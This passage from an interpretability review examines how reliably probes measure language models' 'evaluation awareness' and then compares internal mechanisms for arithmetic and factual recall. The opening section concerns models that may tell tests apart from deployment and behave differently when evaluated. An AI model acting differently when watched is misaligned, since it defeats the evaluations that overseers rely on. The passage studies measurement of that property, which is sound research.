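Noël attributes 27.3 per cent of the directions' variance to the common difference, 39.9 per cent to the wording of the evaluation framing and 31.5 per cent to that of the deployment framing. If all directions have similar lengths, two of them with no framing in common should have a cosine of only about 0.27. Sharing a deployment framing raises this to about 0.59, and sharing an evaluation framing to about 0.67. For any given pair of framings, 25 of the other 35 pairs share neither and five share each one, which gives

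$$\frac{25 \times 0.273 + 5 \times 0.588 + 5 \times 0.672}{35} \approx 0.375$$

This matches the measured average. It also means the 0.3749 makes the method look slightly better than it is, because two research groups that write their own framings would normally share neither.

The wording also changed the conclusions. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that evaluation awareness increases with size across 15 models. Noël tested this on four Qwen2.5 models, using one evaluation framing (a trial monitored by supervisors) and three deployment framings. The correlation between score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 when the deployment text described a task in progress, −0.02 when it described requests from an app, and −0.82 when it described a private chat. Across all 36 pairs of framings, 21 correlations were positive and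 15 negative.

With only four models, a correlation can easily be large by chance. But when Noël estimated the slopes separately on two halves of the test items, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.776, so the differences between framings were largely reproducible. Both signs also appeared in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. These results show that one wording is too few to establish a trend, but they don't refute the original study of 15 models, whose correlation fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when Noël corrected for choosing the best layer.

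Careful matching can leave this problem in place. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that shared a task and matched in style, length and topic, and concluded that the probe was unlikely to capture unrelated features. But the average covers only one framing if the pairs reuse the same wording, rather than 16 if each pair has its own. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which studies models' responses instead of activations, averages over two paraphrases of each item. It notes that ordinary sensitivity to wording could instead explain any difference between framings.

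### Why more wordings help and more items do not

If one framing happens to raise a particular model's score, it does so on every test item, so averaging over more items leaves the effect unchanged. Averaging over framings reduces the effect because another framing may lower the same model's score.

Noël uses a reliability coefficient to express this. It is the share of variance in the averaged scores that reflects stable differences between models, from 0 to 1. With $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of test items,

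$$R = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{v_f}{k} + \dfrac{v_i}{n} + \dfrac{v_r}{kn}}$$

Here $v_f$ measures how differently the models respond to the framings, $v_i$ measures how differently they respond to the items, and $v_r$ is the remaining variance. All three are multiples of the variance between models.

If we set the variance between models to 1, Noël's results imply a $\sigma_{mw}^2$ of about 47 and a $\sigma_{mi}^2$ of about 3.5. With one framing and unlimited items, the last two terms of the denominator vanish and reliability reaches only 1/48, or 0.021. With unlimited framings and the study's four blocks of items, it reaches about 1/(1 + 3.5/4), or 0.53. (Noël's unrounded figure is 0.541.)

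Both values fall short of the usual target of 0.80. Noël's estimate that about nine framings would be enough generously assumes that models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102 AUROC, while scores averaged over the 36 pairs span only 0.023. A spread 4.4 times as wide means a variance about 20 times as large, which makes the target much easier to reach.

The estimate of nine also treats each pair of framings as a single choice. Treating the two sides separately raises the requirement to 56 evaluation framings. For OLMo 2, whose models differed more, the formula gives ten without the generous assumption. These estimates are rough because each comes from only four models.

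Most arithmetic experiments compare tasks within a model and don't need to rank models, so nine isn't a target for them. But the same logic applies. Suppose the task effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and individual scores vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $k$ templates and $n$ prompts per cell in total, the standard error of the average task effect is

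$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With invented values of $\tau = 3$ and $\sigma = 4$, one template with 100 prompts per cell gives a standard error of 3.03. Increasing the number of prompts to 10,000 per cell reduces it only to 3.00, while dividing the original 100 prompts among nine templates reduces it to 1.08.

### A direction without content

The prompts used to score a direction can also differ in wording. Noël scored all 36 directions on a public set of 400 prompts, in which the tests are multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier that used counts of individual words separated the tests from the user requests with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone. Words like "choices" indicated a test, and words like "write" a user request. Any direction that responds to multiple-choice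 questions can therefore score well, even if it was built from perfectly matched prompts.

To find out how well a meaningless direction would do, Noël used directions and prompts published by another researcher, Archit Manek. Each of Manek's directions was an average difference over 204 pairs of prompts. Noël kept the pairs but reversed a random selection of the differences:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = \pm 1$$

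Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations on the two prompts in pair $i$, and $n$ is the number of pairs. The reversals cancel any consistent difference between the two sides. This resembles the control tasks described earlier, but it randomises how the direction is constructed because there is no trained probe.

Each direction's score was the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer. Over four models and two versions of the prompt template, the content-free directions averaged between 70 and 116 per cent of the published scores. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211, and the content-free directions averaged 0.148 or 0.206, depending on the template. For Qwen2.5-7B, they averaged 0.220 and 0.203, both higher than the published score of 0.190.

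Choosing the best layer and ignoring the sign of the difference both push the control's score above zero. The two classes also differ in so many ways that even a random direction picks up some of the difference. If $\delta$ is the vector between the class averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the classes, a random direction has an expected squared separation of roughly

$$\frac{|\delta|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

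where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the total variance over all dimensions. On average, a random direction captures the same small fraction of the squared gap as of the variance, so the number of dimensions cancels. This formula predicts an AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and Noël measured 0.599.

These results don't rule out evaluation awareness in models, and Noël doesn't claim that they do. Some published scores were more than two standard deviations above the control, although which models passed depended on the template. The problem also occurs outside evaluation awareness. Word counts separated a standard set of harmful and harmless requests with the same AUROC of 0.993.

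### Applying the tests to arithmetic and recall

An arithmetic direction would probably pass the reversal test, but passing wouldn't rule out a surface explanation. Like shuffled labels, random reversals cancel the effect of digits along with any effect of calculation, so a direction that only detects digits would pass too.

A more useful control is a direction built only from factual prompts, by subtracting the average activation on facts without numbers from the average on facts with numbers. This direction contains no contrast between calculation and recall. If it separates arithmetic prompts from factual ones nearly as well as the usual direction does, the usual direction's high score is poor evidence that it represents calculation.

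Devbunova's test is easier to adapt. The counterpart of rewriting chat messages as benchmark questions is to rewrite factual questions as word problems:

| Task | Word problem | Trivia question |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | A train has 12 coaches with 40 seats each. How many seats does it have? | Which number is forty times twelve? |
| Recall | A train with 12 coaches and 480 seats leaves Paris. Which country has Paris as its capital? | Which country has Paris as its capital? |

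If a probe trained on the usual two cells, top-left and bottom-right, classifies the bottom-left prompts as calculation, it is relying on the layout or the numbers. Paired training on all four cells should reduce this reliance, but the answers still need to be matched, because only the calculations in this example have numeric answers.

The weakness of a single contrast also applies to comparisons of arithmetic and factual recall, because it follows from how researchers build directions and train probes. Dependence on wording probably applies too, since Poulis and colleagues found it with arithmetic and factual statements. The effects may differ considerably in size, so the 94.5 per cent and the cosine of 0.3749 are not predictions for arithmetic. Whether a prompt is a test depends mostly on its wording and origin, whereas a calculation requires additional work from the model and could leave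 a stronger signal of its own.

Measuring those effects would take a new experiment with several templates for each cell and several sources for each task. Nabi used one template for all 400 prompts, so nobody knows how much that direction would change with another template. Xia and colleagues drew on several sources but computed only one direction from them. The new experiment should compute a direction for each template, report every score and the cosines between directions, and hold out some templates and sources from training. If a probe still separated calculation from recall on the held-out prompts, with the numbers and answers matched, layout and source would no longer be likely explanations. But the probe might still be detecting that the prompt asks for a calculation, whether or not the model carries it out.

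## Interventions on tasks with matched wording

A probe can show that a model's activations contain a signal, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change an activation and check whether the answer changes. Taking the new activation from a second prompt with matched wording removes most surface-form differences from the experiment.

### Why swaps within a template cancel surface form

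The prompts "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" and "What is the sum of 25 and 14?" differ only in their numbers. The researcher runs the first prompt and stores the output of one module, such as the MLP in layer 20 at the last token. They then run the second prompt, replace that module's output with the stored one, and check whether the model's answer moves from 39 towards 18.

Suppose the module's output consists of a part $s$ that comes from the shared template and a part $v(x)$ that depends on the numbers. The swap changes the output by

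$$[s + v(x_1)] - [s + v(x_2)] = v(x_1) - v(x_2)$$

so the shared part cancels. A module that only signals "this prompt contains digits" has the same output for both prompts, and swapping it does nothing. A mean-difference direction between sums and trivia questions would have included that signal.

Surface form cancels out only within one task, though. To claim that arithmetic and factual recall use different modules, the researcher has to compare a map of effects for sums with one for facts. The two maps come from different templates, so surface form can affect the comparison again. The numbers in a sum often come just before the end of the prompt, while "Paris is the capital of" starts with the word that changes. A name may also take up several tokens where a number takes one. And a module's effect depends on what later layers do with its output, which can vary with the template.

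### Late layers for sums, early layers for facts

Stolfo and colleagues made the original comparison of this kind in GPT-J. They used six templates for each of the four basic operations and generated 50 pairs of prompts for every combination. Let $r$ be the answer to the first prompt and $r'$ the answer to the second. If $P$ is the model's probability before the swap and $P^*$ its probability after it, the indirect effect of module $z$ is

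$$IE(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

If a swap raises the probability of 18 from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers the probability of 39 from 0.6 to 0.3, the relative changes are 4 and 1, and the indirect effect is their average, 2.5.

Three kinds of module had large effects: the first-layer MLPs at the number tokens, the middle-layer attention modules at the last token, and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. This suggests that attention moves information about the numbers to the last token, where the late MLPs produce the answer.

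But a late MLP could also have a large effect because it carries the numbers themselves. To check this, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a module that carries only the result should then have little effect, while one that carries the numbers should still matter. They summed $\ln(IE + 1)$ over all MLPs and calculated what share came from the last token in the upper half of the network:

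| Model and task | Share with different answers (%) | Share with the same answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, arithmetic in digits | 40.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-J, arithmetic in number words | 27.8 | 4.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B, arithmetic in digits | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| LLaMA 7B, arithmetic in digits | 36.1 | 7.5 |
| GPT-J, finding a number in the prompt | 8.7 | – |
| GPT-J, facts | 4.2 | – |

The drop from 40.2 to 4.4 per cent is good evidence that the late MLPs handle the result, because the wording, length and type of answer are the same in both conditions.

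Part of the drop may come from the formula. When $r = r'$, the indirect effect becomes $\frac{1}{2}(q + 1/q - 2)$, where $q = P^*(r)/P(r)$. In the main experiment, a swap that multiplies one probability by 1.5 and divides the other by 1.5 gives an effect of 0.5. Here, multiplying the single probability by 1.5 gives only 0.08. For a tenfold change, the effect is 9 in the main experiment and about 4 here. The formula therefore shrinks moderate effects more than large ones, which could by itself lower the late MLPs' share. Stolfo and colleagues also measured effects as differences in log probability, which avoids this problem, and reached the same conclusions.

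Another of their experiments changes the model's ability while keeping the questions the same. Pythia 2.8B answered 0.9 per cent of questions with three numbers correctly before fine-tuning and 39.7 per cent after. The late MLPs' share rose from 13.5 to 24.7 per cent. Surface form can't explain this increase, but not all of it is specific to the result, because the share in same-answer pairs also doubled, from 6.7 to 13.6 per cent.

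The number-finding prompts are a control in which the model only has to copy a number from the prompt, as in "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" Their late share is far below that of the arithmetic prompts, so a numeric answer is not enough to produce a large late effect.

To test factual recall, Stolfo and colleagues swapped activations between prompts with the same relation but different subjects. They used six relations, including birthplace and capital. The largest effects were in early MLPs at the subject's tokens. When choosing among the possible answers, GPT-J answered 65.0 per cent of these prompts and 67.8 per cent of the arithmetic prompts correctly, so accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference in results between the two tasks.

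Long names probably lower the late share for facts somewhat, because every extra subject token adds early MLPs to the total. A rough calculation suggests that this effect is too small to matter much. The calculation assumes that everything outside the late MLPs comes from the tokens that change. With two number tokens and a late share of 40.2 per cent, each token contributes 0.74 times as much as all the late MLPs together. At that rate, a subject would need about 31 tokens to bring the share down to 4.2 per cent.

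The factual experiment has no control in which the subject changes but the answer stays the same. Lyon and Marseille are both in France, so swapping between them would show which modules carry information about the city and which carry information about the country. Without that test, the early effects show where the subject's identity affects the output, but not where the model retrieves the answer.

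### Which neurons the tasks share

Stolfo and colleagues then swapped single values, which they call neurons, in the MLP output at layer 19. For each task, they listed the 400 neurons, out of 4,096, with the largest effects. Two random lists of that length would share 9.8 per cent of their neurons on average.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap (%) | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits and in words | 50 | Calculation, question templates | How the numbers are written |
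| Arithmetic and finding a number | 22–23 | Numbers in the prompt, numeric answer | Calculation, question templates |
| Arithmetic and facts | 9–10 | Little | Nearly everything |

The digit and word versions of arithmetic overlap with number finding almost equally, so the way numbers are written seems to matter little here. About 13 of the 40 percentage points above chance in the first row also appear in the second, and could come from dealing with numbers in general. The other 27 points could come from calculation or from the question templates, which the two versions of arithmetic share with each other but not with number finding.

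The neurons important for arithmetic and those important for factual recall overlap about as much as expected by chance. This is consistent with a difference in processing but doesn't isolate one, because the two tasks differ in nearly every other way too. Comparing arithmetic with recall of numeric facts would be more informative. Stolfo and colleagues point out that the overlap measure also ignores the size of each neuron's effect. Two tasks could therefore share their five most important neurons and still have a low overlap.

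### Circuits for calculating and spelling out

Kisako and colleagues kept the expression fixed and changed the instruction, in the crossed design described earlier. That design accounts for four of their ten tasks. A fifth asks which term of an expression to calculate first, and a sixth consists of word problems. The other four test language:

- choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"
- choosing "she" after "The mother cried because"
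- finding the head word of the lowest constituent in a short sentence
- completing "roses, and other" with a category such as "flower"

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and three sizes of Qwen3. Each pair consists of a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens but different answers. For example, "The answer to 2 * 12 + 3 = is" is paired with "The answer to 13 - 4 + 9 = is".

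The method scores every connection, or edge, between two modules. It takes the difference in the sending module's output between the two prompts and multiplies it by how strongly the answer depends on the receiving module's input. An edge that carries only the shared template scores zero because the difference is zero. The 2.5 per cent of edges with the largest absolute scores form the task's circuit.

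Kisako and colleagues compared circuits in two ways, one of which was edge overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Edge overlap was low for most pairs of tasks, but relatively high between the two versions of calculation and between the two rewriting tasks.

The other measure, cross-task faithfulness, tests whether the circuit from task B can do task A. The model runs a clean prompt from task A, but every edge outside B's circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. If $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the clean answer to the corrupted one, then

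$$F(A,B) = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

averaged over the pairs. A value of 1 means that the circuit restores the model's full preference, and 0 means that it restores none of it. Kisako and colleagues then divide by the score of task A's own circuit. The table gives the results of this division, worked out from their unscaled scores:

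| Circuit → task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate in words → calculate in digits | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Spell out → calculate in digits | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Calculate in digits → calculate in words | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Calculate in digits → spell out | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
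| Name a category → calculate in digits | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

In Llama and the Qwen models, changing how the expression is written makes little difference. The circuit for calculating in words does nearly as well on digits as the digit circuit. Changing the instruction matters more, especially for the digit circuit, which recovers less than half of the spelling-out task in every model. This suggests that circuits don't mainly follow the tokens in the prompt, since "2 * 12 + 3" produced different circuits under the two instructions.

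The type of answer doesn't explain the gap either. Calculation and converting a spelled-out expression into a formula both give answers in digits, yet the digit calculation circuit recovers only 0.30 of the conversion task in Llama and 0.40 in Qwen3 8B.

The circuit for word problems similarly recovers between 0.76 and 1.05 of calculation in digits, although the same researchers' earlier probe had classified word problems as language. A model might therefore use many of the same parts for bare sums and word problems even when a linear probe clearly separates the two. But in the two 8B models the word-problem circuit also recovers 0.79 to 0.90 of spelling out, so part of what it shares with bare sums may be general handling of numbers. The models also answered at most 36.8 per cent of the word problems correctly.

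### Limits of the circuit comparison

Kisako and colleagues point out that the spelling-out circuit can partly do arithmetic in Llama. It scores higher in the two larger Qwen models, at 0.80 and 0.85 compared with 0.71 in Llama. Some sharing is expected because both tasks require reading the same numbers, and a model may also work out the sum when instructed only to spell it out. Kisako and colleagues suggest instead that a fixed-size circuit contains unnecessary edges. When they used the smallest circuit that restored at least 0.85 of its own task in Qwen3 8B, the spelling-out circuit became worse at other tasks.

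The category-naming circuit is harder to explain because it recovers 0.59 of digit calculation in Llama, even though category naming involves no numbers. The digit calculation circuit recovers only 0.06 of category naming. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language circuits are largely separate, but only the second result supports this conclusion.

Dividing by a circuit's own score exaggerates such transfers, because Llama's digit circuit restores only 0.58 of its own task. But the category circuit restores 0.34 even before the division, so 0 probably isn't the right baseline for the arithmetic columns. Testing random circuits of the same size would show how much of the 0.71 for spelling out is meaningful.

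Gemma doesn't follow the main pattern in one direction. Its circuit for calculating in words recovers 0.63 of digit calculation, hardly more than the 0.61 recovered by its circuit for spelling out. Gemma got most of the worded expressions wrong, so the circuit may describe a calculation that often fails. Qwen3 1.7B also got most of them wrong, with only 45.4 per cent right, but its circuits follow the main pattern.

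The scores also depend only on the first token of the answer. A model needs only the word "two" to begin spelling out "2 * 12 + 3", and it can get that word from the first number alone. In Qwen and Gemma, the first token of "27" is "2", so the calculation circuit has to produce only the leading digit.

Kisako and colleagues rescored four tasks in Qwen3 8B using complete answers instead of first tokens, though they still derived the circuits from the first token. Scores changed little for calculation in words and the two rewriting tasks, except that the circuit for calculating in words did worse on the rewriting tasks. Most language circuits did worse at identifying the first term to calculate, so first-token scoring had overstated their performance on that task.

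None of the ten tasks is a standard test of factual recall. Category naming comes closest, since it depends on facts such as a rose being a flower. But it differs from arithmetic in digits, answer and subject as well as in processing, so the study's best evidence concerns calculating and rewriting.

### Is arithmetic itself recalled?

To calculate 6 + 2 * 5, a person has to see that the multiplication comes first. The models' calculation circuits don't seem to contain this step in a recognisable form. In the two 8B models, the circuit for identifying the first term recovers only 0.40 to 0.50 of digit calculation. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may handle several terms at once, from memory or with rules of thumb.

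In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such rules in Llama 3 8B and three other models. They used bare prompts such as "226 - 68 =" and kept only those the model answered correctly. By swapping activations between prompts, they identified a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance when they set everything outside the circuit to its average value. As in GPT-J, the late MLPs at the last token produced the answer.

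Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough. Many responded to simple patterns. One fired on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when an operand was even or fell within a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

A model can combine several rough rules to reach an exact answer, even for a sum it has not seen before. Suppose one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another those that end in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules allow 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third. Of these rules, only the range rule comes from the study.

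Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by switching off neurons. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. The drop was generally smaller on other prompts. All the prompts were arithmetic and had the same layout, so the difference is hard to attribute to surface form.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models rely on neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers, and call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". In their account, the model stores rules about numbers and combines them for each new problem, which makes the distinction between calculating and recalling much less clear. However, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 must already have some information about the difference between the two operands, so calling it a memorised rule doesn't show that no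 calculation took place. The researchers also defined the rule types themselves, and they note that models with one token per digit may work differently.

### Damage that affects both arithmetic and facts

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) also tested the connection, by removing parts that a model seems to use for reciting memorised text and measuring which other abilities the model lost.

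Merullo and colleagues' method uses the curvature of the training loss, or how sharply the model's errors increase when its weights move in a given direction. Average curvature is high in directions the model uses for many kinds of text, and almost flat in those that matter only for a few memorised passages. They removed the flattest directions from the MLPs in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. The share of memorised training passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent.

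They then compared benchmark scores with those of the original model:

| Type of task | Share of original score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

Performance fell on both arithmetic and factual recall, slightly more on arithmetic. On this measure, arithmetic is closer to factual recall than to logical reasoning, which is a problem for studies that use arithmetic as an example of reasoning.

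The type of answer could explain some of the pattern. Arithmetic and closed-book questions usually have one correct answer among many possible ones, so slight damage can easily make the model answer wrongly. A logic question may have only two possible answers, and when a question comes with a text, the model can often copy the answer from it. A comparison within MMLU-Pro makes this explanation less convincing. The mathematics and computer science questions are both multiple-choice, but the mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent while the computer science score hardly changed (26.1 to 26.3 per cent).

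The damage can be specific. On one word problem, the original and edited models wrote the same steps and got the same intermediate results, but the edited model then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues say that other responses changed more.

Losing two abilities together doesn't show that the model produces them in the same way. The edit may have removed separate directions for arithmetic and for facts. Merullo and colleagues also say that arithmetic may depend on a precise mechanism that is easily damaged, not on memorised sums. The effect on factual recall also varied by relation. Accuracy fell little on the most common relations but by 78 per cent on companies' chief executives.

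Kean and Boix-Adsera also found that logic could be separated from both arithmetic and facts. They looked for the smallest set of directions that would preserve a model's judgments about simple logical arguments when they removed everything else. Two directions were enough in layer 22 of Qwen3 8B, and one in layer 21 of Gemma 4 12B.

When Kean and Boix-Adsera removed only the logic directions, average accuracy on logic fell from 0.99 to 0.51, where chance is 0.50. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions and one-digit multiplication hardly changed. When they kept only the logic directions, accuracy on logic didn't change, but accuracy on the other tasks fell to chance or below. These interventions provide little evidence about whether arithmetic differs from factual recall, because they affected both tasks in the same way. One-digit products are also among the arithmetic results that a model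 is most likely to have memorised. Kean and Boix-Adsera didn't use two-digit products because Qwen got only half of them right.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 46 tasks in six models, instead groups arithmetic, logic and code together as formal reasoning. Switching off the neurons most selective for one task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same group by an average of 25.9 per cent, much more than on tasks in other groups. Arithmetic and logic may therefore share some neurons, even though removing the logic directions leaves multiplication intact. If tasks within a group also tend to have similar formats, some of the shared neurons may respond to the format rather than the reasoning.

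When Kean and Boix-Adsera removed the logic directions from the last layer they tested in Qwen, accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell to zero when the response labels were 1 and 2, but was unaffected when they were A and B. Without the second set of labels, the intervention would have seemed to erase the model's factual knowledge, when it had only disrupted the model's ability to answer with a 1 or a 2.
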